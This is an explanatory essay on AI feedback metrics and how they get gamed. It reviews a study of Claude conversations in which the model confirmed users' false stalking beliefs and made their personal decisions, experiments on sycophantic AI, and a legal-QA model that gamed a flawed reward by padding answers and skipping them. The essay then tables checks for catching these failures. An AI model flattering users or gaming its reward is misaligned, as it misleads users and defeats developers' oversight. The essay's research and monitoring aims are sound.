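After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A thumbs-up measures this poorly because users usually give it before they know how the advice will turn out. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this problem in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations in which Claude risked misleading users or making personal decisions for them had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average in conversations where users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with regret.

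Two of the four researchers were Anthropic staff. The conversations came from ordinary use, and nobody tuned Claude for the main analysis, so that analysis tests how users' experience relates to their feedback but can't show the effect of optimisation.

### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the example of a user who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude agrees without question, the user may come to believe something false about the partner. If Claude tells them to put self-protection ahead of communication, they may set aside a value of their own. If Claude drafts a confrontational message and they send it unchanged, they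 may have done something they would not have done on their own.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a user values or what happened next, so Sharma and colleagues measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, values or actions. For beliefs, the risk comes from Claude confirming or inventing false claims. For values and actions, it comes from users handing moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude, so a conversation can carry this risk even if the advice was excellent. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who has power over a patient whether or not the treatment is right.

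They also looked for "actualised" disempowerment, where the same conversation contains signs that the harm had occurred. One such sign is a user writing "I should have listened to my own intuition" after sending a message that Claude had drafted.

The sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as routine coding, leaving about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe in every category. Language models also described the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

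| Type of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

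In severe cases of reality distortion, Claude wrote things like "CONFIRMED" to people who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. In severe cases of action distortion, some users asked Claude for the exact wording of nearly every message to a romantic interest. Users mostly sought out these responses, and few pushed back.

### How far to trust the classifier

To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three types of distortion and four risk factors such as emotional attachment to Claude. Opus chose the same level as the person for 74% of the 350 labels and was within one level for 96%.

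The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level for everything except severe cases. The 22% of ratings that were off by exactly one level also matter. The comparison with thumbs-up groups moderate and severe conversations together, so rating a mild conversation as moderate is enough to put it in that group.

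A sample of 50 is also too small to show how many of the severe cases are genuine. Even if Opus had wrongly rated none of 50 harmless conversations as severe, its true error rate could be as high as 6%, far above the severe rates in the table, which are all below 0.1%. The first filter helps by removing most harmless conversations, but it also removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat the rates as precise.

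The researchers tested the labels for actualised distortion less. They adjusted the instructions until the results matched their own judgement on a handful of real examples, but they found no real examples to test on for value judgements.

### Thumbs-up before and after the consequences

Claude's users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues classified 563,612 of these rated conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% had a thumbs-up. The next table compares each category's thumbs-up rate with that baseline.

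| Type of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgement | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Action | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

The fall for actions fits the idea that people change their minds once they see the results. But the comparison is partly circular, as the researchers recognise, because the classifier uses expressions of regret as one of its signs, and a user who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The classifier was given only the conversation up to the rated message, so any regret it detected came before the rating. These ratings are therefore a small, accidental sample of delayed judgements from the few people who came back to the same conversation to complain.

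The result for value judgements is weaker still. The researchers report a low thumbs-up rate for actualised cases in the rated conversations, but they had found no genuine example while developing the classifier and none in the main sample, so it is hard to know what the classifier was detecting.

Reality distortion is the most troubling category because the ratings showed no sign of a problem even when the harm seemed to have occurred. People wrote "you've opened my eyes", and some then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most still believed the false story, so they had no reason to give a thumbs-down.

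### Why the flagged conversations might score higher

Few users rate a conversation, and those who do may be unusual. In this invented example, 80% of users are satisfied whether or not the conversation is flagged, but satisfied users are more likely to rate a flagged one, perhaps because they feel attached to Claude.

| | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
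| Thumbs-up | 16 (2% of satisfied users) | 24 (3% of satisfied users) |
| Thumbs-down | 4 (2% of the others) | 4 (2% of the others) |
| Share of thumbs-up | 80% | 86% |

Selective rating alone raises the share by six points here, even though users liked the two kinds of conversation equally. It could also lower the share, if people who felt misled were especially keen to report it. We can't tell from the data which happened, because nobody asked the users who left no rating.

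Classifier error could hide or create a difference. If Opus flagged harmless conversations at random, the flagged group would look more like the average, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one. But some errors may not be random. The instructions for the first filter list "user gratitude disproportionate to service provided" and a lack of pushback as reasons to keep a conversation for review. Grateful users who don't argue are also likely to press thumbs-up, so the filter may have selected for high ratings.

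The dates of the conversations also matter a little. The overall share of thumbs-up rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, and moderate or severe potential also became more common, especially after May 2025. Flagged conversations therefore come disproportionately from months when users gave higher ratings overall. If flagged conversations were twice as common from June onwards, their timing alone would raise their share of thumbs-up by about one percentage point. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern of ratings in every subject area but do not describe checking it by month.

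The study offers no evidence that training on approval caused the rise after May 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles or to rate such conversations.

The researchers also found that subjects such as mental health made up a larger share of rated conversations in months when their rate of disempowerment potential was higher (correlation 0.92). For software, the correlation was −0.92. This is weak evidence of what users prefer, because any two quantities that rise over the same 14 months will correlate. Disempowerment potential rose generally while software's share fell, which could produce the negative correlation without any change in users' preferences.

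### Does a preference model reward the same behaviour?

Sharma and colleagues ran one experiment that did involve optimisation. They tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers first had Claude write 3,600 conversations, each ending in a request, such as a plea to settle a moral question, that invited a disempowering reply. They kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. As a mild form of optimisation, the researchers selected the reply the preference model scored highest from groups of increasing size.

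The share of disempowering replies barely changed as the groups grew. It would have risen if the preference model had learned the pattern in the thumbs data, and fallen if the model penalised disempowerment. Training on this preference model would therefore probably not remove the behaviour, at least on these artificial prompts. The experiment provides little evidence about training directly on thumbs-up ratings, a different and cruder signal.

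The published examples also show that the disempowerment label can be debatable. In one, a tired user with a deadline hasn't eaten by 1 pm and asks Claude to "just decide for me". One reply orders the user to stop and eat. The other gives the same advice but asks what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first reply 0.84 and the second −0.14, but the researchers' grader classed the first as disempowering. Many people in that position would also prefer the first reply. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader sometimes classed identical advice differently depending on whether the reply added a phrase such as "but you know best".

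### Randomised studies of the same question

The Claude data are observational, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, randomly assigned people to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI.

The researchers first measured how often 11 widely used models endorsed what a user had done. On general requests for advice, the models did so 47% more often than human advisers. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

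In the first experiment, 804 people read about a conflict in which the forum had blamed the user, then read one AI response and answered questions as if they were that user. In the second, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed the average answer on seven-point scales.

| Question | Hypothetical conflict | Participant's own conflict |
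|---|---|---|
| Was I in the right? | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Would I try to repair the relationship? | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| How good was the response? | +0.6 | +0.5 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. Sycophancy therefore raised the assistant's ratings and also made people less inclined to apologise or put things right.

These experiments are stronger evidence than the Claude data that people can approve of replies that have bad effects. But participants answered every question straight after the chat, so the experiments measured their intentions, not whether they later apologised or wished they had. It's also unclear how many participants in the second experiment should have apologised. The forum had judged the hypothetical conflicts but not the participants' real ones, and the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous situations. Less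 willingness to apologise might be a good result for someone who had done nothing wrong.

Longer trials can show what happens after the first impression. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from warm and social to cold and formal, by strengthening or weakening an internal pattern linked to seeking a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, to one version. Participants talked to it about either emotional or political topics for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. For some participants, the model remembered earlier conversations, and for others it did not.

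Sharma and colleagues summarise this trial together with another by Luettgau and colleagues, which studied people who took personal advice from AI. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being. That isn't evidence of harm, and people may value company or advice that leaves their well-being unchanged. But the trials give reason not to assume that an assistant people enjoy also improves their lives.

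### Should developers overrule a thumbs-up?

One view is that approval is the best evidence of what users value, and that developers should be very reluctant to set it aside. Users know things about their own circumstances that a classifier can't see in a single transcript. Delegation can also be a sensible choice. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that people who use AI to write all their code aren't necessarily disempowered. Sharma and colleagues accept that their results may partly reflect a lasting human desire to defer, and that adults sometimes choose to give up authority.

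Their definition also supports this view. They hold that each person must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its judgement for theirs, even if it means well. A developer who trains Claude to stop giving direct answers because users like them too much is also substituting their own judgement for the users'. With that training, the user who hadn't eaten would have asked for a decision and got a question instead.

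The opposing view is that a rating can only reflect what the user knows when they give it. Someone who has just been given a well-written message to send to an ex-partner can judge the writing but not how the ex-partner will react. On this view, a later judgement doesn't overrule the user, because the same person is judging with more information. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that the assistant can also distort the user's judgement. Participants who rated the sycophantic AI highly had become more certain that they were right, and its replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

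Of roughly 13,000 conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, only about 2% showed signs that it had occurred. This low rate seems to favour trusting approval, but the classifier could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and wrote about it. Someone whose message ended a friendship might never mention it to Claude, and any earlier thumbs-up would stay in the data. The 2% is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate, though there is no evidence in the data that most of the other users regretted anything.

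Selective rating and classifier error weaken both positions. If the people who rate are unusual, a high share of thumbs-up is poor evidence of what users in general value, including whether they prefer disempowering replies. If the classifier often labels good advice as disempowering, the high ratings may be deserved. The Claude data therefore can't establish how often approval is misleading, but they do show that a developer shouldn't expect thumbs ratings to reveal these conversations. If users had found them noticeably unpleasant, the share of thumbs-up should have been lower.

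Both sides could accept the user's own verdict after the consequences are known, which narrows their disagreement. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews and studies that follow people across several conversations, but they did neither, and they did not ask any users who gave a thumbs-up whether they still approved. Independent researchers would have struggled to do this because they lack access to the conversations, although Anthropic has since let three outside institutions run their own studies of Claude's usage with the same privacy-preserving tool.

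Asking users again later would help most with actions, because people can see how a message or a career move turned out. It would help less with false beliefs. A user who still thinks their family is part of a conspiracy may approve of the conversation months later, and a developer would need to check the facts to discover that the conversation had misled the user.

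## Which checks detect a gamed metric

Asking users again after they have seen the consequences tests whether their feedback reflects their experience. Other checks test whether the metric reflects that feedback, or whether it still does once developers have tuned a system to it. A metric can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the seven cases, the checks that found faults in tuned systems mostly examined the systems' outputs directly and used information that the score left out.

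### Before optimisation

| Check | Procedure | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out correlation | Compare the metric with ratings that nobody used to build it | A metric unrelated to people's ratings | Tricks that are rare before tuning | About 80 ratings or more |
| Coverage | Match the metric's verdicts to comments that nobody used to build it | Complaints that no metric picks up | Severity, and anything people didn't write down | A few minutes of a person's time per comment |
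| Degraded-output tests | Make outputs worse in known ways and see whether the score falls | A metric that overlooks familiar faults | Faults that raise the score | Model calls, plus a person to check the edits |
| Finding the best-scoring output | Work out or write an output with the highest possible score and have a person read it | Rewards for repetition, padding or leaving things out | Judge errors that only a long search would find | Some hours of expert time |

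Testing the metric before tuning missed the problem in two of the cases. Meta's predictor of heart reactions and the GPT-4o-mini judge of medical answers both looked accurate on ordinary outputs but rewarded bad outputs during training.

Degraded-output tests are more useful when some of the edits imitate what a system might do to score higher. Ryan and colleagues included no such edits when they tested AutoMetrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did include them, and they exposed the fault before any training.

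Finding the best-scoring output is the only one of the four checks that directly shows where optimisation leads. For the tutoring index, a few lines of algebra show that this output is one activity repeated five times. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately trained a language model on legal questions with a flawed reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words. The instructions required the model to finish with "Yes" or "No", but the reward gave no credit for answering. The reward also kept rising with length up to about 308 words, while the model had room for only about 190. A developer could therefore have worked out in advance that the best-scoring output is an essay that fills the space with citations and jargon.

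After training, the share of outputs containing a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%, and the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7%. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of room, but the reward encouraged this behaviour either way.

An LLM judge has no formula to maximise, so a developer can instead have a model write an answer that meets every criterion but is still bad. *Rubric Armor* uses this method.

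### During and after optimisation

| Check | Procedure | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Have a judge that played no part in training mark the same outputs against the same criteria | Errors peculiar to the training judge | Faults in the criteria, and errors that both judges make | Model calls, often to a more expensive model |
| Held-out criteria | Score the outputs on criteria kept out of the reward | Qualities that the reward omits or underweights | Faults for which nobody wrote a criterion | Expert time to write the criteria |
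| Comparison without the rubric | Have judges choose between old and new outputs without seeing the rubric | Omissions, and bad ways of adding up criteria | Which of these is to blame, and the judges' own biases | Model calls or raters' time |
| Results by component and user group | Report each part of the score, and each group of users, separately | Losses that the average hides | Faults that no component measures | Little computation, but enough data for every group |
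| Blind re-rating with unchanged controls | Have people rate old and new outputs without knowing which are which, and include some that haven't changed | A fall in quality that raters can see | Consequences that appear later | Often hundreds of ratings |
| New open comments | Ask people what is wrong with the new outputs | Faults that nobody anticipated | Faults that people don't notice or mention | Time to read the comments |
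| Delayed ratings | Ask the same users again once they know how things turned out | Advice that pleased people and then failed | False beliefs that users still hold | Weeks of waiting, and many people who don't reply |

An independent judge needs to make different mistakes from the training judge, which matters more than whether it is a stronger model. Tian and colleagues prove that if a trick raises both judges' scores by the same amount, a test that uses only the gap between the scores is no better than guessing. In their medical experiment, 24.6% of the wanted criteria received credit from only the training judge after ordinary training. Their method reduced this to 22.0%. Both judges used the same rubric, so neither figure includes faults in the rubric.

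Sahoo and Shenk built a monitoring score to detect text that merely looked lawyerly. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also encouraged, so it was not an independent check. Training raised it from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, where it could no longer separate good answers from bad ones. The researchers also tested whether citations looked plausible. In one set of outputs from the trained model, all 12 case names passed, because the test checked only their form, not whether the cases existed.

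Each component's score is easier to interpret next to the score that random choices would get. Before tuning, the tutor in the study by Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz seemed best at choosing an approach to the subject, scoring 0.37. Random choices would have scored 0.25 on that decision but 0.14 on choosing the mental task, so the scoring tables accounted for much of the tutor's apparent strength on the first. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz also recommend giving a tutor pairs of cases that differ in one respect, such as what the learner already knows, and scoring how its decisions change. This test would immediately catch a tutor that sets every learner the same task.

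Open comments are worth reading by hand. Two educators read 99 of the tutoring study's comments about a plan's weakest aspect. They found complaints about repetition in 19% to 25% of the comments on tuned plans, whereas an automated search of all the comments found 16%. In the educators' reading, tuned plans that drew this complaint had an average rating of 2.2, compared with 3.2 for the other tuned plans, a wider gap than the automated search found.

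A developer could also use AutoLibra to turn new comments into a check. Zhu and colleagues normally extended the old metrics after each round, but found that a completely new set covered people's comments equally well. The developer could score the tuned agent on both a new set and the metrics used to tune it. A rise in the old scores alone would suggest gaming.

Delayed ratings are most informative when users are randomly assigned to different versions of the system. Sharma and colleagues note that they had no data on how users would have rated a different reply at the same point in the conversation. Even if they had found many regretful users, some might have regretted the alternative too.

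### The checks in the seven cases

In the next table, "caught" and "missed" show whether a check found a known fault when somebody used it. "Passed" means somebody used the check and nobody has shown that the tuned system gamed its metric. Words in brackets are inferences about whether an unused check would have caught the fault. A dash marks an unused check where no gaming is known. "Unused" means the published accounts don't describe the check, though companies may have run it privately.

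| Check | AutoLibra | AutoMetrics | Tutor | Rubric training | Live products | GPT-4o | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out correlation | – | Passed | Unclear | Missed | Missed | (unlikely) | (unlikely) |
| Coverage | Passed | – | (unlikely) | (unsure) | (unlikely) | (unsure) | (unlikely) |
| Degraded outputs | – | Passed | (unlikely) | Caught | (unlikely) | (unsure) | (unsure) |
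| Best-scoring output | – | – | (likely) | Caught | (likely) | (likely) | (unsure) |
| Independent judge or test | Passed | Passed | (unsure) | Caught | Unclear | (unsure) | Caught |
| Held-out criteria | – | – | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Comparison without the rubric | – | – | Caught | Caught | (unsure) | Missed | (unsure) |
| Components and groups | Passed | – | Caught | Caught | Missed | (unsure) | Caught |
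| Blind re-rating with controls | – | – | Caught | (likely) | (likely) | (unsure) | (unlikely) |
| New open comments | Passed | – | Caught | (likely) | (likely) | Caught | (unsure) |
| Delayed ratings | – | – | (unsure) | (unsure) | (unsure) | (likely) | (likely) |

The independent tests for AutoLibra and AutoMetrics were task success and a database check. The tutoring study's educators didn't know about the index, so their re-rating also counts as a comparison without the rubric. Their first ratings were too uniform to test the index's correlation properly, so that entry is marked "unclear". In the Claude study, nobody had tuned the system. The fault there was that thumbs ratings failed to flag risky conversations. A single classifier served as both the independent judge and the held-out criteria.

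The same check can succeed or fail depending on what it measures. Han and colleagues split the results of Meta's live test by type of conversation but counted only hearts, so the split missed the unnecessary goodbyes that a simple word count detected. OpenAI's side-by-side comparisons needed no rubric and still favoured the sycophantic model, but its testers' comments pointed to a problem.

### Watching the correlation during training

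A developer with reference scores can also compare them with the proxy throughout training. Sahoo and Shenk did this with a rolling correlation:

G(t) = correlation between proxy and reference scores over the most recent W outputs.

The check correlated the reward with a reference score over a window of W = 128. The reference score was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if there was no recognisable answer. A sound reward was expected to give a correlation near 1, and a gamed one a correlation that drifted towards 0 or below. The correlation stayed around 0 and ended at −0.020, while the average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7.

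We would expect this from a reward that never had anything to do with correctness. The correlation never fell from a healthy level, so the experiment doesn't show that the monitor can detect when a useful proxy stops being useful. Sahoo and Shenk ran the training once, with no sound reward for comparison. Even a useful proxy's correlation with the true reward may be far below 1. The AutoMetrics score that improved the airline agent had a Kendall's τ of only 0.25. Short dips also mean little, because with 128 outputs, two unrelated scores will often have a correlation anywhere between −0.17 and 0.17.

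The reference score also had a weakness. It counted a correct answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and a missing answer as 0, so it fell only slightly when accuracy collapsed. Before training, 50% of the test answers were correct, 40% were wrong and 10% were missing, for an average of 0.10. After training, 7% were correct, 4% were wrong and 89% were missing, for an average of about 0.03.

Sahoo and Shenk also calculated a "regret gap", the proxy's gain minus the reference's gain after converting both to a common scale:

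Regret gap = (rise in proxy) − α × (rise in reference).

By the end of training, the proxy had gained about 1.1 points that the reference didn't match. The conversion factor α between the two scores was estimated from the first tenth of training, on the assumption that both were still rising. But within that tenth, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy rose. It would be safer to estimate α from a run in which people had confirmed that quality improved.

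Both monitors need a reference score for every output in the window. These scores are easy to get for legal questions with known answers. A developer monitoring user experience in the same way would need people to rate 128 outputs for each independent reading.

### Why the average matters as well

Correlation can fall when a system has simply improved. Suppose the quality of its outputs varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the metric and users' ratings each add an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between metric and ratings is

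1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.80.

Now suppose that tuning makes nearly every output good, so that quality varies with a standard deviation of only 0.25. The correlation becomes

0.25² / (0.25² + 0.5²) = 0.20.

The metric is as accurate as before and users are better off. The correlation fell only because the outputs are now so similar that most of the remaining differences in score are error.

A metric's correlation with user experience can also rise while the experience gets worse. In the first section's worked example, the correlation was 0.61, and 1% of outputs used a trick that raised the score but made the experience worse. If tuning made every output use the trick, users would be about 2 points worse off, but the correlation would rise to 0.71 because the trick would shift all the scores equally.

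In the tutoring study, the educators agreed with one another more as the plans got worse, so tracking only that agreement would also have misled a developer. A developer also needs to compare the average reference score before and after tuning, regardless of how the correlation changes.

### Searching for groups that a proxy misleads

PROXIMA, the method that Amudala tested on simulated experiments, looks for these groups in a company's past A/B tests, where both the early signal and the long-term result are available. It calculates three quantities:

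- ρ, the correlation across tests between the effect on the early signal and the long-term effect;
- D, the share of tests in which the two effects have the same direction;
- F, the "fragility rate", which is the share of group results in which the early effect in that group points the opposite way from the long-term effect for all users.

The reliability score is 0.6 × (ρ + 1)/2 + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F), which ranges from 0 to 1. The best early signals scored 0.80 on the advertising data, with a fragility rate of 13%, and 0.62 on the short-video data, with a fragility rate of 68%.

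The definition of F has an awkward consequence, which this invented test illustrates.

| Users | Early watch time | Long-term retention | Flagged by PROXIMA? | Does the signal mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Up | Up | No | No |
| Occasional | Down | Down | Yes | No |
| Heavy | Up | Down | No | Yes |
| All | Up | Up | | |

PROXIMA flags the occasional users, for whom the early signal was right. It doesn't flag the heavy users, who watched more at first and then left, although Amudala uses this situation to explain why the method is needed. Amudala defined flagged groups this way because a manager sees the early signal for a group and wants to know whether it supports the right launch decision overall. A developer can find the groups whose early signal is misleading by comparing each group's early results with its own long-term results.

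Chance can also produce many flags. If a change has no real effect on a group, the early signal will point the wrong way about half the time. Amudala acknowledges that the method doesn't correct for testing many groups. A developer could require a statistically significant difference, or check whether the same group is flagged across repeated tests.

Amudala reports that the best early signals led to the right launch decision 98.4% of the time on average. But following them meant launching all 80 simulated changes, and the long-term results justified 79 of those launches. A company that launched everything without looking at any metric would have done equally well. Amudala also cites a harder test, an evaluation of a related method on 200 real A/B tests at Netflix. Early predictions were 95% consistent with results after 63 days, but only 79% of the recommended launches were correct.

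None of these tests involved a system that developers had repeatedly tuned to raise the early signal. PROXIMA can help a company choose a proxy and decide which groups to watch, but the company would have to repeat the comparison on tuned versions of its system to find out whether the proxy still worked.

### How many ratings a re-rating needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether tuning has lowered users' average rating by 0.3 on a five-point scale. Ratings have a standard deviation (σ) of 1. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size (δ), known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test. The usual formula for the number of independent ratings per version is

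n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 1 / 0.09 ≈ 175.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because δ is squared, small drops are expensive to detect.

| Drop to detect | Ratings per version |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 1.0 | 16 |

These numbers apply to each comparison, so a developer who wants to detect a drop of 0.3 separately in five user groups needs 175 ratings per version from each group. For delayed ratings, the numbers refer to replies received. If one user in five replies, the developer has to contact 875 users per version to get 175 ratings.

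The formula assumes that every rating is independent. In practice one person often rates several outputs, and a strict rater will tend to be strict about all of them. If different people rate the two versions, the required number is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of ratings per person and r is the correlation between ratings by the same person. With eight ratings each and r = 0.2, the multiplier is 2.4, and the developer needs 420 ratings per version instead of 175.

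The same people can instead rate both versions equally often. A strict rater then lowers both averages by the same amount, which leaves the difference between versions unchanged. If a person's ratings are correlated only because of how strict that person is, the requirement falls to 175 × (1 − 0.2) = 140. The reduction is smaller if raters also differ in how much they prefer one version.

Having several people rate the same output creates a similar problem, because an unusually bad output lowers all their ratings. From 175 ratings of ten outputs, a developer can judge those outputs much more reliably than the system as a whole. Developers should spread the ratings over many outputs and use the same prompts for both versions, so that neither gets harder prompts.

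Rating unchanged controls in each round shows whether raters have become stricter. The tutoring study had eight control plans with about 50 ratings in each round. If the ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, that is enough to detect a shift of about 0.55. This was sensitive enough for checking a fall of 1.43, but would not be for a suspected drop of 0.3. If both versions are still available, it is better to mix their outputs in random order in a single round, so that any change in strictness affects both.

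### Why a reference measure wears out

A reference measure works because nobody optimises for it. But a developer who repeatedly uses reference scores to choose between versions is optimising for those scores, even if they are never used in training.

Part of the problem is luck. Suppose a developer makes 20 equally good versions, collects 175 ratings of each and releases the one with the highest average. Each average has a typical chance error of 1/√175, or about 0.08. The highest of the 20 averages will typically be about 0.14 points above that version's true value, so the developer will report an improvement that doesn't exist. This is regressional Goodhart in the measure that was meant to guard against it.

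Repeated attempts also weaken a pass mark. Suppose the developer blocks any release whose rating is significantly lower than the old version's. With 175 ratings per version, a new version whose true rating is 0.3 lower will still pass 20% of the time. If the developer responds to each failure with a minor change that doesn't fix the fault, then tests again with new ratings, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

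Biases in the measure also build up. If raters slightly prefer long or flattering replies, each choice between versions favours the one that produces more of them. OpenAI's A/B test could have had this effect when the company used it to choose among candidate models.

A developer can keep reference measures reliable for longer by using one for everyday choices and reserving another for the final decision. Recording how many versions have been compared on each measure also helps, as does regularly replacing the prompts and raters. Collecting new ratings for the chosen version removes the 0.14 that was due to luck, but it doesn't correct for a preference for flattery that the new raters share with the old ones. Detecting that preference requires different evidence, such as users' later reports of whether the advice worked.
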